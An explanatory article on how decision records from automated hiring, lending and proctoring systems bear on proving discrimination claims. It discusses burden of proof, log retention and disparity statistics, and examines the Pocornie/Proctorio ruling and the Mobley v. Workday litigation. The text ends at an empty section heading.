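# Designing AI decision records so that people harmed by automated decisions can prove it

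## What a person harmed by an automated decision has to prove

Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies use software to score, rank and filter people. An automated decision is one that such a system makes, or that a person makes based largely on its output. People who believe an automated decision has harmed them can complain or sue, for instance under discrimination, data protection or contract law. They then need evidence, and most of it is held by the vendor, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it to decide about people. A decision record is everything these two organisations keep about one decision: the inputs, the system's version and output, the threshold for passing, anything a human did, and the result.

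A hypothetical 52-year-old woman applies online for a job as an accountant. A few days later, the company emails her a rejection that gives no reasons. She suspects that software screened her out and that her age was a factor, but the email is the only document she has.

### The elements of a claim

A person who sues over an automated decision is called the claimant, or the plaintiff in US courts. Her claim fails unless she proves every element of it. The U.S. District Court, District of Minnesota's *Glossary of Terms* defines elements as the individual components of a claim. They differ from one legal ground to another, but for an automated decision she usually has to prove four things.

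| What she has to show | What would show it |
|---|---|
| A system took part in the decision | A log entry for her application, with the name of the system and the time |
| What the system did with her data | The inputs as the system held them, the system version, the output and the threshold |
| This was wrong or unlawful | For an error, the true facts and a re-run; for discrimination, the results of comparable people |
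| She lost something because of it | What a human did after the output, the final result, and how the other candidates fared |

A log is one or more entries that a system writes automatically as it runs. Re-running a decision means putting the same or altered inputs through the same version of the system and comparing the outputs.

Her difficulties start with the top row. The refusal would read the same whether a recruiter or a model had rejected her, and *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) points out that people who do not know a system took part cannot suspect it of discriminating. A deployer may also admit to having the software but deny that it affected the decision. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found defendants arguing that humans kept the final say, or that the system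 had no role in the workflow that affected the claimant. A log of what the recruiter opened, and when, would do much to settle this, because the deployer would struggle to argue that a person decided if nobody opened her application between the score and the email.

The same log can help show whether the score caused her loss. If a recruiter rejected her application without seeing the score, the score didn't affect the outcome. Even a faulty score may have made no difference if forty stronger candidates applied, so she also needs information about the other candidates.

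The middle rows are easier to see in symbols. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe a decision in a form that, slightly simplified, says that the system accepts a person when

p(x) > t

Here x stands for the facts about her as the deployer recorded them, p for the model that uses those facts to estimate a probability (that she will repay a loan, say), and t for the deployer's chosen threshold. Nobody can recompute her score without knowing which version of the system produced it, or tell whether a score of 0.42 meets the threshold without knowing t.

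Each symbol also marks something that can go wrong. The recorded facts may be false. The model may make poor estimates for people like her. The threshold reflects how many mistaken refusals the deployer will tolerate. She can argue that it is too harsh, but that challenges the policy and does not show an error in her case. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision epistemically incorrect when it differs from what the true facts and the true probability would have produced at that threshold. They call it normatively incorrect when it misjudges the person, as when a bank turns away someone who would have repaid. Whether a rejection was normatively incorrect usually stays unknown, because a record can't include an applicant's results in a job she never got.

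### Her own file and other people's

Suppose the system misread an applicant's CV and recorded her as having no accounting qualification, although she has the certificate. If re-running the system with the corrected entry lifts her over the threshold, she has strong proof that the decision was wrong, without needing anyone else's data. This argument assumes that the model is sound, but a deployer can hardly dispute that while it continues to use the model. Spotting the error is harder. As Freiesleben and colleagues note, she knows only what she typed in, while other entries may come from databases or from public records about somebody with the same name.

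Her suspicion about age is a different kind of claim, called disparate impact or, in European law, indirect discrimination. It concerns harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. The company need not have intended the harm, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains, but the claimant has to show that the rule falls disproportionately on the group. Say the system passes 40% of applicants under 40 and 20% of those over 40. Her own record shows only that she is 52 and was rejected. A system that passed both groups at the same rate could also reject most people her age, so the disparity is visible only in the records of all applicants. Cen and colleagues make the more general point that one person's input and output are not enough to tell whether the result reflects something about her, an effect on her group,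 or a mismatch between the population used to build the system and the people it now judges.

New York's financial regulator dealt with both kinds of question when it investigated the Apple Card, a credit card, in 2021. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), the bank could identify the factors behind its decision on every person who had complained, such as credit score, income or missed payments. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination. The individual explanations alone could not have established that, because each could be accurate even if the system put one group at a disadvantage. Showing disparate impact requires comparing approval rates across groups, often followed by regression analysis, which tests whether a gap remains after accounting for legitimate business factors.

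Somebody must also have recorded who belongs to which group. The file may include age but often omits ethnicity or disability, and Xenidis describes how European restrictions on collecting such data hamper investigations. *Private Again* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which shoppers buy through AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision and can conceal whom they act for. A retailer that sees only agents has no customer demographics to hand over, even if a court orders it to. Rejected applicants can't easily assemble the table themselves either, since each received a separate email and doesn't know who the others are.

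### Why an explanation is not yet evidence

A company may give its reasons for a decision and still leave the person harmed unable to check them. In *Beyond Explanation*, whose evidence includes a survey of 168 legal cases, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a borrower who is refused a loan because of her insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio. She now knows the lender's account of the decision, but she cannot check its figures, see how it treated similar borrowers, or find out whether other figures would have changed the answer. Stewart calls these checks verification, which requires access to the inputs, the outputs or the logic; comparison, which requires similar cases or aggregate patterns; and testing, which requires a chance to submit altered inputs and see the result. Even if the borrower learned that her risk score was 0.73, she still could not recompute it.

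An explanation can help her prove her case when it contains a fact she can check. If the lender's letter puts her debt payments at 48 per cent of her income, but her bank statements and payslips show 30 per cent, the letter and her own papers together are evidence of an error. Many explanations contain no such fact. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. A language model coded them, and Brandes checked the coding. In 18 of the statements, no free text said why the item fell under the rule.

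Technical explanations of a model are also limited as evidence that a decision was wrong. A common method called LIME varies the inputs around one person's case and fits a simple formula to the results, to estimate which facts raised or lowered the score. Suppose it indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved a borrower's chances. This looks absurd and may well point to a fault, but Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if she is right that a larger loan shouldn't help, the conflict can establish only that the model's estimates are off somewhere near her case. The decision about her can still be correct, and since most models err somewhere, the lender has little reason to reverse it.

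Better grounds would be false input data, relevant facts that the system never considered, or disagreement among equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other choices would have produced different but equally good models. If 60 of 100 such models reject her and 40 accept her, the estimated chance that a randomly chosen one of them is wrong about her is at least 40 per cent, provided that her data are correct. That would be a serious argument in her favour, but even a complete decision record would not contain it, because somebody would first have to train the other models.

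Brandes proposes that the record must be true, and that a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. The decider should write the record when making the decision, because nobody can later tell a late but accurate account from a rationalisation. Automatic checks are of limited help. A standard format check accepted a record whose rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all blank, and a false record passes every check that Brandes defines. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues tampering with records by adjusting their timing, categorising events favourably or falsifying entries.

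### Logging, retention and access

Whether a person harmed by an automated decision gets usable evidence depends on what the system logs, how long the vendor and deployer keep the logs, and who can see them. These are separate choices, and a good choice on one does not make up for a bad choice on another. For example, a company can log every step but delete the logs after a month, or keep them for ten years without letting anyone see them.

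Laws on the retention period, the time for which an organisation must or may keep a record, show how separate the choices are. The eCFR's *Preservation of records made or kept*, the US federal rule on employment records, requires employers to keep application forms and other hiring records for one year. Once someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep everything relevant until the matter ends, including the applications of all the other candidates for the same job. The rule therefore protects the table that a disparate impact claim needs, if the applicant files a charge within the year. California has required four years since October 2025, and its rule expressly covers automated-decision data, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The federal rule, though,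 covers only records "made or kept", so if a screening tool stores a yes or no and discards the score, the employer has no score to preserve.

Some records last only briefly. Cen and colleagues describe a Canadian visa dispute over Chinook, a tool that presented applicants' details to immigration officers in spreadsheets that lasted no longer than a day. They also warn that a vendor may update or retire a model before anyone can examine it. Even a score kept for four years is of little use for a re-run if the model version that produced it is gone.

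In a US lawsuit, a person harmed by an automated decision gets access to the records mainly through discovery (called disclosure in Europe), the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant evidence. Discovery begins only after she has sued, which takes money and usually a lawyer. Federal courts also consider whether her request is relevant and proportionate, and she may have to justify it with facts that only the records contain. This circular requirement is central to what Cen and colleagues call the privatization of proof.

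The vendor may also say that the system is a trade secret. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets* notes that disclosure remains lawful where EU or national law requires or allows it. Even so, the vendor's claim leads to a dispute over who may see the information and on what terms, and the privacy of the other applicants leads to another.

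### Who loses when the record is missing

The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact stays unproved. In civil cases the claimant generally bears it, according to the official definitions in Public.Law's *burden of proof*. If this rule applied without adjustment, every gap in the record would favour the side that keeps the record.

Discrimination law in the European Union therefore allows the burden of proof to shift to the employer. If the claimant establishes facts that raise a presumption of discrimination, the court assumes that discrimination occurred unless the employer proves that it treated her equally. But Xenidis reports that courts sometimes set a high threshold for raising this presumption. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed AI liability directive that would have made such presumptions somewhat easier to establish.

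Galina Meister, a Russian engineer born in 1961, applied twice to a German company for a software developer post and got neither an interview nor a reason. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) that EU law gave her no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information could be one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. The German Federal Labour Court then dismissed her case because the refusal alone was not enough, the National Law Review reports. An employer's silence can therefore strengthen a case that already has other facts in it, but it gives little help to the applicant with one email, who has almost no other facts.

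Claimants against the state may fare better. Human rights bodies have shifted the burden of proof onto state authorities when the facts lie wholly or largely within the authorities' exclusive knowledge. The Council of Europe considers that decisions involving AI arguably meet this condition. This could help someone whose benefits a welfare office has stopped, but it does not obviously help someone with a claim against a private employer.

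Courts can also draw an adverse inference, the conclusion that missing or withheld evidence would have hurt the side that should have produced it. Whether they can do so depends on whether that side had a duty to create or keep the evidence. If the company deleted her score after she had filed a charge, it broke the federal preservation rule and gave the court a reason to draw the inference. If it deleted the score in the thirteenth month, when no complaint had been made or was expected, it did what the rule permits. If the system never stored a score, she would first have to find a law that required the company to log one. Without such a law, the ordinary burden of proof applies and the missing score counts against her.

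## Exam software in Amsterdam: the burden of proof shifts and the login data decide

In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that rules on discrimination complaints, shifted the burden of proof to VU Amsterdam in a complaint by Robin Pocornie, a student there, about its exam software. It was the first time the Institute had done this in a case about an algorithm. Pocornie had been able to gather enough evidence without seeing how the software worked. In October 2023 the Institute decided that the software had not discriminated against her, relying on login data that the university had analysed itself.

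### From the webcam check to the complaint

Pocornie, who is Black, took a master's degree in bioinformatics in 2020–21, when the pandemic had pushed most exams online. To prevent cheating, the university used Proctorio, a program that monitors students through their webcams. Before a student could see the questions, the program used face detection to check that somebody was there. This technique looks for any face, unlike face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) lists her complaints that the program showed messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and that it several times shut her out during an exam until she logged in again.

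According to *This Student Is Taking On 'Biased' Exam Software*, a 2023 WIRED article, she sat ten online exams, the first in September 2020, and the program found her face only when she shone a floor lamp on it from close up. She left the lamp on throughout because she feared that the program would otherwise throw her out.

She complained to the university and asked it to stop using the program. Pocornie later wrote that it took months to find the right office, and the university then refused. It had asked the vendor, also called Proctorio, which denied any discrimination and cited an outside audit that it kept confidential. *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan*, a written exchange between a member of parliament and the education minister, records that the university relied on this audit (Van der Laan and Dijkgraaf, 2022).

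In July 2022 Pocornie took the matter to the Institute, with help from the Racism and Technology Center, a volunteer organisation. The most she could win there was a finding in her favour, because the Institute's rulings are not binding and it cannot impose fines or award damages, as Erasmus Magazine points out.

### Why the burden moved to the university

The Institute based its interim ruling on both sides' agreement that Pocornie had sometimes had trouble with the program, and on academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on dark skin. One common reason, according to *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Institute, is that developers trained the system mainly on photographs of light-skinned people.

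That research concerned face detection in general, so it could not show how Proctorio's version behaved in VU Amsterdam's exams. The Institute accepted it because Pocornie had no effective way to examine the program, and because the Court of Justice of the European Union lets claimants in that position rely on more general data. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), for example, a researcher at an Austrian university argued that a law on fixed-term contracts put women at a disadvantage. The Court held that she could use general labour market figures if statistics on the workers the law affected were difficult for her to get.

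The line of cases behind this began with *Danfoss* (1989), a dispute over pay. The Danish company Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for things such as flexibility and training. Employees could not see how the company set the supplements, so a woman who earned less than a man could not find out why. Their union compared the wages of 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average. The Court held that when a pay system completely lacks transparency, and a woman shows for a relatively large number of employees that women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate.

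Patrick Kelly had less information than Danfoss's workers, who could find out what their colleagues earned. University College Dublin had refused him a place on a master's course, and he believed he was better qualified than some of the women who got in. He asked for the documents on the other applicants, but in *Kelly* (2011) the Court held that EU equality law gave him no right to them. It added that national courts must make sure a refusal to disclose does not defeat the law's purpose. In *Meister*, the case of the Russian engineer, the Court followed *Kelly* but let the German courts count the company's refusal alongside other facts, such as her undisputed qualifications.

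To shift the burden of proof, a claimant needs more than an employer's refusal to explain its algorithm. *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, a Dutch law article, argues that the burden should shift if the employer will not or cannot explain its algorithm and two or more people from the same protected group have been disadvantaged.

Sometimes very little evidence is enough to shift the burden of proof, because the circumstances leave few other explanations. The Dutch article cites a ruling of August 2023 in which the Institute presumed discrimination after an applicant who had entered only a name and an age received an automated rejection. The post was still vacant, which counted in the applicant's favour. The article also describes a case from Bologna in 2020, in which a union showed that the delivery company Deliveroo's algorithm penalised riders who accepted work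 and then went on strike. The algorithm treated all cancellations alike, whatever the reason. The court saw a possible link with union membership and presumed discrimination without requiring statistics, and Deliveroo failed to rebut the presumption.

Article 18 of the EU's Pay Transparency Directive (2023) goes further than these rulings. If an employer has not met its transparency duties and a worker claims pay discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, even if the worker has no other evidence. Those duties include telling staff the criteria for setting pay and, on request, the average pay of men and of women who do the same work or work of equal value. The burden of proof stays with the employer unless it proves that its breach was manifestly unintentional and minor. Under Article 20, courts must also be able to order the employer to disclose relevant evidence in its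 control.

Member states had until 7 June 2026 to turn the directive into national law. The Dutch government said in 2025 that it would miss the deadline and was aiming for January 2027. The rule covers only pay discrimination between women and men, although the EU's new product liability law uses presumptions in a related way. Under a similar rule for automated decisions, a missing log could be enough to shift the burden of proof, if another law required the deployer to keep one.

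### Ten weeks to prove the opposite

By the time of the interim ruling, VU Amsterdam had produced log data on Pocornie's logins and restarts and argued that neither her delays nor the number of restarts was exceptional. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered the data incomplete because they did not sufficiently compare her with other students. The university had not provided the other students' average login time, Erasmus Magazine reports. The Institute also gave no weight to the vendor's audit, which nobody could inspect. It allowed the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

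Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, reported in its newsletter, *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), that the university responded with a statistical report by one of its own professors. The university argued that Pocornie had not had significantly more trouble than other students in the same exam, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023).

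Proctorio, the vendor, says in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that she took 15 exams and got into each within a minute, except for one delay of two minutes. When a student fails the webcam check, a chat with a support agent opens automatically. The company says that in the chat about the slow login, she herself established that her glasses were the problem. It has no chat transcripts for her other exams, from which it infers that she passed every other check in one or two attempts.

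WIRED counted ten exams, which differs from the vendor's count, and neither the vendor nor WIRED explains why. The vendor's figures also cover only entry to the exams, but Pocornie had complained about restarts during them as well.

The Institute issued its final ruling, number 2023-111, on 17 October 2023. It found that Pocornie had not experienced more problems than other students, and that hers had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. It added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. The Institute did not fault the university for never having tested the program for bias before using it. Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* explains that, under the pressure of the pandemic, the university had relied on what the vendor told it.

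The university did lose on its handling of Pocornie's complaint. It took seven months to start dealing with the complaint, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised to her but described the finding as one of insufficient care, without using the word "discrimination". Proctorio then terminated its contract with the university. In *Our Commitment to Our Principles*, the company's founder, Olsen, cited the university's careless treatment of the complaint.

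She won on the point she could prove without logs. Someone who complains in writing has her own dated copy of the complaint and can count the months until a reply.

### What the login data could establish

The Institute asked whether skin colour had caused Pocornie's problems. Her supporters wanted it to examine whether the program worked less well for dark-skinned students in general, and Bits of Freedom objected that it had looked at her case in isolation. In *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, Jansen Reventlow (2023) similarly objected that the Institute had told a Black woman that racism was probably not why the technology had failed her, even though researchers knew that it failed Black people more often.

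The Institute had a good reason to focus on her case, since she had complained about her own exams. Weerts notes that an accuracy rate for a group can't show with certainty what happened to any one member. A program that misses dark-skinned faces more often can still fail a particular dark-skinned student because her connection dropped. General research could raise a suspicion but not establish what had happened on her laptop.

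Her logins, in turn, reveal little about the program. To find out whether it is biased, one would compare its false negative rate across groups, which for face detection is

false negative rate = faces the program missed / all faces in front of the camera

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the program misses 2% of light-skinned students and 5% of dark-skinned ones, at one check per exam. Over 15 exams, a dark-skinned student then has a probability of

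0.95¹⁵ + 15 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.83

of failing at most one check. For a light-skinned student the figure is about 0.96. A nearly clean record is therefore what one should expect in either case, even though the program fails one group two and a half times as often. With a thousand checks per group the difference would be hard to miss, at around 50 failures against 20. But a university normally has no record of its students' skin colour, so it could not simply sort its logs this way.

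The lamp also raises a doubt about the individual finding. A login time measures how long a student waited, and someone who switches on a bright light before she starts may not wait at all. If Pocornie needed the lamp because of her skin colour, she was at a disadvantage in every exam, including those she entered within a minute. Proctorio replies that face detection depends on lighting for everybody. Login times can't show whether a white student in the same room would also have needed a lamp. A re-run using webcam images of different people, with and without the extra light, could have tested this. But somebody would have had to keep the images or recreate the conditions, and storing images of students' faces creates privacy problems.

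Pocornie's side was able to criticise the university's analysis. At the request of the Racism and Technology Center, Bits of Freedom argued that the professor's report did not prove the program free of discrimination. But a critique is weaker than a separate analysis. An independent analyst might have picked another comparison group, looked at the slowest logins instead of the typical ones, or counted every failed attempt. This would have required the other students' logs, which the data protection right of access would not have supplied because it covers only a person's own data.

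Shifting the burden of proof does not solve this problem, because the university still holds the logs. When only the defendant can analyse them, it can choose the method that suits it, and the claimant has to find the flaws without access to them. The interim ruling did force the university to produce a comparison it had not offered before, which is a real gain. The comparison would have been more useful if the Institute had also had an independent expert run it, or had let Pocornie's expert use the same data with the names removed.

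The standard for rebutting a presumption also affects how much such an analysis has to prove. According to *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, Dutch lawyers generally agree that an employer only has to produce facts that cast serious doubt on what the court presumes, not prove the opposite. If the presumption rests on individuals who were disadvantaged, the employer can point to others from the same group who were not harmed. The burden then returns to the claimant, who probably cannot meet it because the algorithm is still opaque to her. In Pocornie's case, the Institute went further than finding serious doubt and stated that the university had shown that her problems had other causes.

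A defendant without any records would have been worse off. The Dutch article observes that an employer can hardly prove that it did not discriminate if it cannot explain or document the basis for a decision. VU Amsterdam's defence succeeded because the university could still analyse its log data more than a year after the exams. Deployers who expect the burden to shift therefore have a reason to keep whatever logs are likely to clear them. But they may never log what a claimant would most like to see, such as each failed detection with the image that caused it.

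### Evidence from outsiders, and a duty to check

Six days before the final ruling, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published a test of Proctorio's face detection on a database of photographs. VPN Guide's *RTL News* (2023) reports that the program performed significantly worse on Black faces. Several academics backed the conclusion. Proctorio objected that the test did not resemble an exam because none of the photographs came from a webcam. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, but the company was withholding the audit that might have settled the matter. The test also couldn't show what had caused Pocornie's problems, which was the question before the Institute.

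Group-level evidence from outsiders carried much more weight in February 2025, when the Institute ruled on Meta's job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had bought job advertisements on Facebook and let Meta's algorithm choose which users in the Netherlands would see them. The gender breakdown that Facebook gives advertisers showed that the algorithm had delivered an advertisement for receptionists overwhelmingly to women and one for mechanics overwhelmingly to men. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, complained, and the Institute ruled that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex.

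Several things made that case easier to prove. Anyone can buy an advertisement, so the claimants could generate evidence themselves, under real conditions and as often as they liked. Meta already held its users' gender and reported it back. The disparity was also far larger than legal writers usually require. The Dutch article mentions a proposed threshold at which one group's chance of a favourable result is at most 75% of the other's.

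It also mattered that the two organisations challenged the algorithm's effect on all users, because Meta could not answer by showing that one woman had seen plenty of job advertisements for mechanics. EU law prohibits discrimination in employment even when there is no identifiable victim, and Dutch law lets suitable associations and foundations bring such complaints to the Institute. A similar complaint about Proctorio would have concerned the program's overall error rates, but it would still have needed data on students' skin colour or a test with volunteers in front of their webcams.

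English law lets people challenge a public body's system without proving that it is biased. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of cameras in Cardiff to scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. Public authorities in Great Britain must give proper consideration to equality when they carry out their functions. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to make sure the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court made no finding that the software was biased.

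The force had an excuse similar to VU Amsterdam's. Its vendor treated details of the training data as commercially confidential, so the police could not examine them. The judges found the vendor's position understandable but held that a public authority could not delegate its duty and that the secrecy did not discharge it. If the Institute had applied this standard, the university's reliance on Proctorio's word would have been a breach, regardless of what the login data showed about one student. The police, though, could not cite a pandemic as an excuse, and the English duty does not extend to most private companies. The duty also concerns what an authority checks, so a claimant who wins on this ground has not shown that the system harmed her.

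The police offered figures on the people the system had flagged, including how many of the alerts were false, but the court found that these could not rule out bias. The false positive rate for a group is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people in that group who passed the cameras and were not on the watchlist. The system almost immediately deleted the faces of people who did not match, to protect their privacy, and nobody had recorded how many of them were Black, white, male or female.

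## Mobley v. Workday: who holds the records of a rejected job application

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit about hiring software, much of the evidence probably still exists, but it is split among the vendor, Workday, its lawyers and hundreds of employers. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined his age discrimination claim, and the court had not yet decided whether the software discriminates against anyone.

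### From a hundred rejections to a nationwide claim

Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Candidates click on a job advertisement and land on a Workday page within the employer's website, where they create an account and upload a CV. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, and he has anxiety and depression. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge, Lin (2024), recounted his allegation that he had applied for more than 100 jobs this way since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down. One job's requirements matched the work he was already doing for the same company on contract. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

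Mobley had the times of these rejections, and they helped his claim survive Workday's motion to dismiss. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* explains that the court considered the number of rejections, their timing and his allegation that Workday had used biased training data, which together made it plausible that the algorithms had rejected him for something other than his qualifications. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so Mobley did not yet need anyone else's records.

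Workday argued that discrimination law did not apply to it because it only sells software. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, and she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had handed part of their hiring over to its tools. Without this theory, Mobley would have to sue each employer separately, and each has records only of its own applicants. Workday is the one company connected with all those employers, and as the defendant it has to answer discovery requests.

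In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which people with similar claims can join by opting in. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could belong to the group. In response, Lin pointed to the company's discovery answers, which described Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and gives the employer a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She treated the use of such features as a "unified policy", and its effect on older applicants as a question common to the whole group, however much weight an employer gives to the result.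 The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the standard for certification at this stage is low. The order mainly allowed the plaintiffs to notify others who might join.

The court's 2026 rulings dealt mostly with which claims could continue. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the effect of a 6 March order as "not much, carry on". In June, Lin let the claims under California law proceed. Duane Morris lawyers explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law, and that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Lin also dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck out the theory that Workday was liable for its own hiring.

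Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they cannot, so the age claim could still fail for a reason unrelated to the evidence. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

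### Three steps and the records for each

US law on disparate impact also shifts the burden of proof, but later in a case. General research helped shift it in Pocornie's case before the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whereas an American plaintiff normally needs statistics on the practice itself. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) sets out the steps under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination on grounds such as race and sex.

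| Step | Who must prove it | Records needed | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparity | Plaintiff | Each applicant's group, the tool and version used, its output, and who advanced | Employers; the vendor for versions |
| The practice is job-related and necessary for the business | Defendant | What the tool measures, and how well people with high scores do the job | Vendor and employers |
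| A less discriminatory alternative exists and the defendant refuses to adopt it | Plaintiff | A way to re-run the tool, the applicants' inputs, and results from other versions | Vendor for the model; employers for the inputs |

The word "particular" in the first step is a problem for someone who sees only a rejection. A hiring process may include a program that extracts skills from the CV, another that scores them and a recruiter who reads the top of the list. Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge the whole process as one practice if she can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis, but showing that also requires some knowledge of the process.

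Employers can defend against age claims more easily. They have to prove only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and there is no third step in which the plaintiff can win by proposing a better alternative. The 15,000 people in the collective therefore depend heavily on the first step, and on records that include applicants' ages.

### Why the records of one employer may not be enough

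Suppose that 1,000 applicants from each of two racial groups go through the same screening tool, which advances 60 from the first group and 90 from the second. The ratio of the two rates is

(60 / 1,000) / (90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.67

The usual test is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally consider a group to have suffered an adverse impact if its success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. The first group would have needed 72 successes to reach that threshold.

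A ratio takes no account of luck. Experts therefore also divide the gap by its standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance. The tool advances 150 of the 2,000 applicants, or 7.5%, so the gap in standard errors is

(0.09 − 0.06) / √(0.075 × 0.925 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 2.5

If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would occur about 1% of the time. In a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that chance is a doubtful explanation for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations.

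The plaintiffs might instead have only one employer's records, in which 6 of 100 applicants from the first group advance and 9 of 100 from the second. The ratio is still 0.67, but the gap is only about 0.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The Guidelines warn against relying on differences in small numbers. Ten such employers could each argue that their own figures prove nothing, although their combined records are the same as those in the first example.

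Pooling the records carelessly can also make it look as if employers treat the groups differently when they don't. Suppose employer A advances 20% of applicants from each group and employer B advances 5% from each. If 100 people from the first group apply to A and 900 to B, 65 of them advance. If 300 from the second group apply to A and 700 to B, 95 advance. The ratio of the groups' overall advancement rates is 0.68. Statisticians avoid this problem by comparing the groups within each employer and then combining the results. For ten employers that each advance 6 of 100 applicants from one group and 9 of 100 from the other, this method also gives a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The method works only if every record identifies the employer, and preferably the vacancy too.

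Combining results from different employers also assumes that they used the same practice. Workday disputes this, saying that the case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data and which each customer switches on and configures for itself. To answer that, the plaintiffs would need to know which feature, version and settings produced each result. Large differences would require analysing each feature separately, which would make the samples smaller again.

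### Finding the employers that used the tools

Applicants can recognise a Workday page but cannot tell whether the employer has switched on the AI features, so the court needed a list of the employers that had. Workday wanted to leave out customers of HiredScore, a company it bought in 2024, because HiredScore's features use different algorithms. In an order of 29 July 2025, Lin postponed that argument to the decertification stage. According to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025), she allowed Workday to omit customers only if it could "determine definitively" that they had received no scores or rankings from the features, so customers stayed on the list if Workday's records were inconclusive.

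HR Dive reported that Workday also objected to the plaintiffs' plan for identifying employers, saying it could affect the company's "competitive positioning". In its *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that disclosing even a general list of customers could harm the company. Two days later, on 28 August, the court chose to use an intermediary in its *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025). Applicants would enter the names of the employers they had applied to since September 2020, and an outside administrator would check them against Workday's list. Anyone with a match could join. Lin told the parties to discuss whether the plaintiffs should see the list as well.

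This was a workable compromise between access and secrecy. Either side could ask the judge to resolve disputes over which customers belonged on Workday's list, and if the list turned out to be incomplete, Workday would have to pay for the administrator to check the applicants again. But people had to remember where they had applied over almost five years, and several of the plaintiffs had sent out hundreds of applications. The plaintiffs also had to find these people through social media at their own expense, because the order ruled out notices on the Workday platform, where the applicants had accounts.

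A match showed only that an employer had used one of the features at some point, possibly for another vacancy or in another year. Under Lin's plan, the employers would then be asked in discovery whether the tools had recommended each person. She required the plaintiffs to prove that they had not been recommended. Workday now relies on this gap, arguing that there is "no evidence" that its features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

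### The discovery order of May 2026

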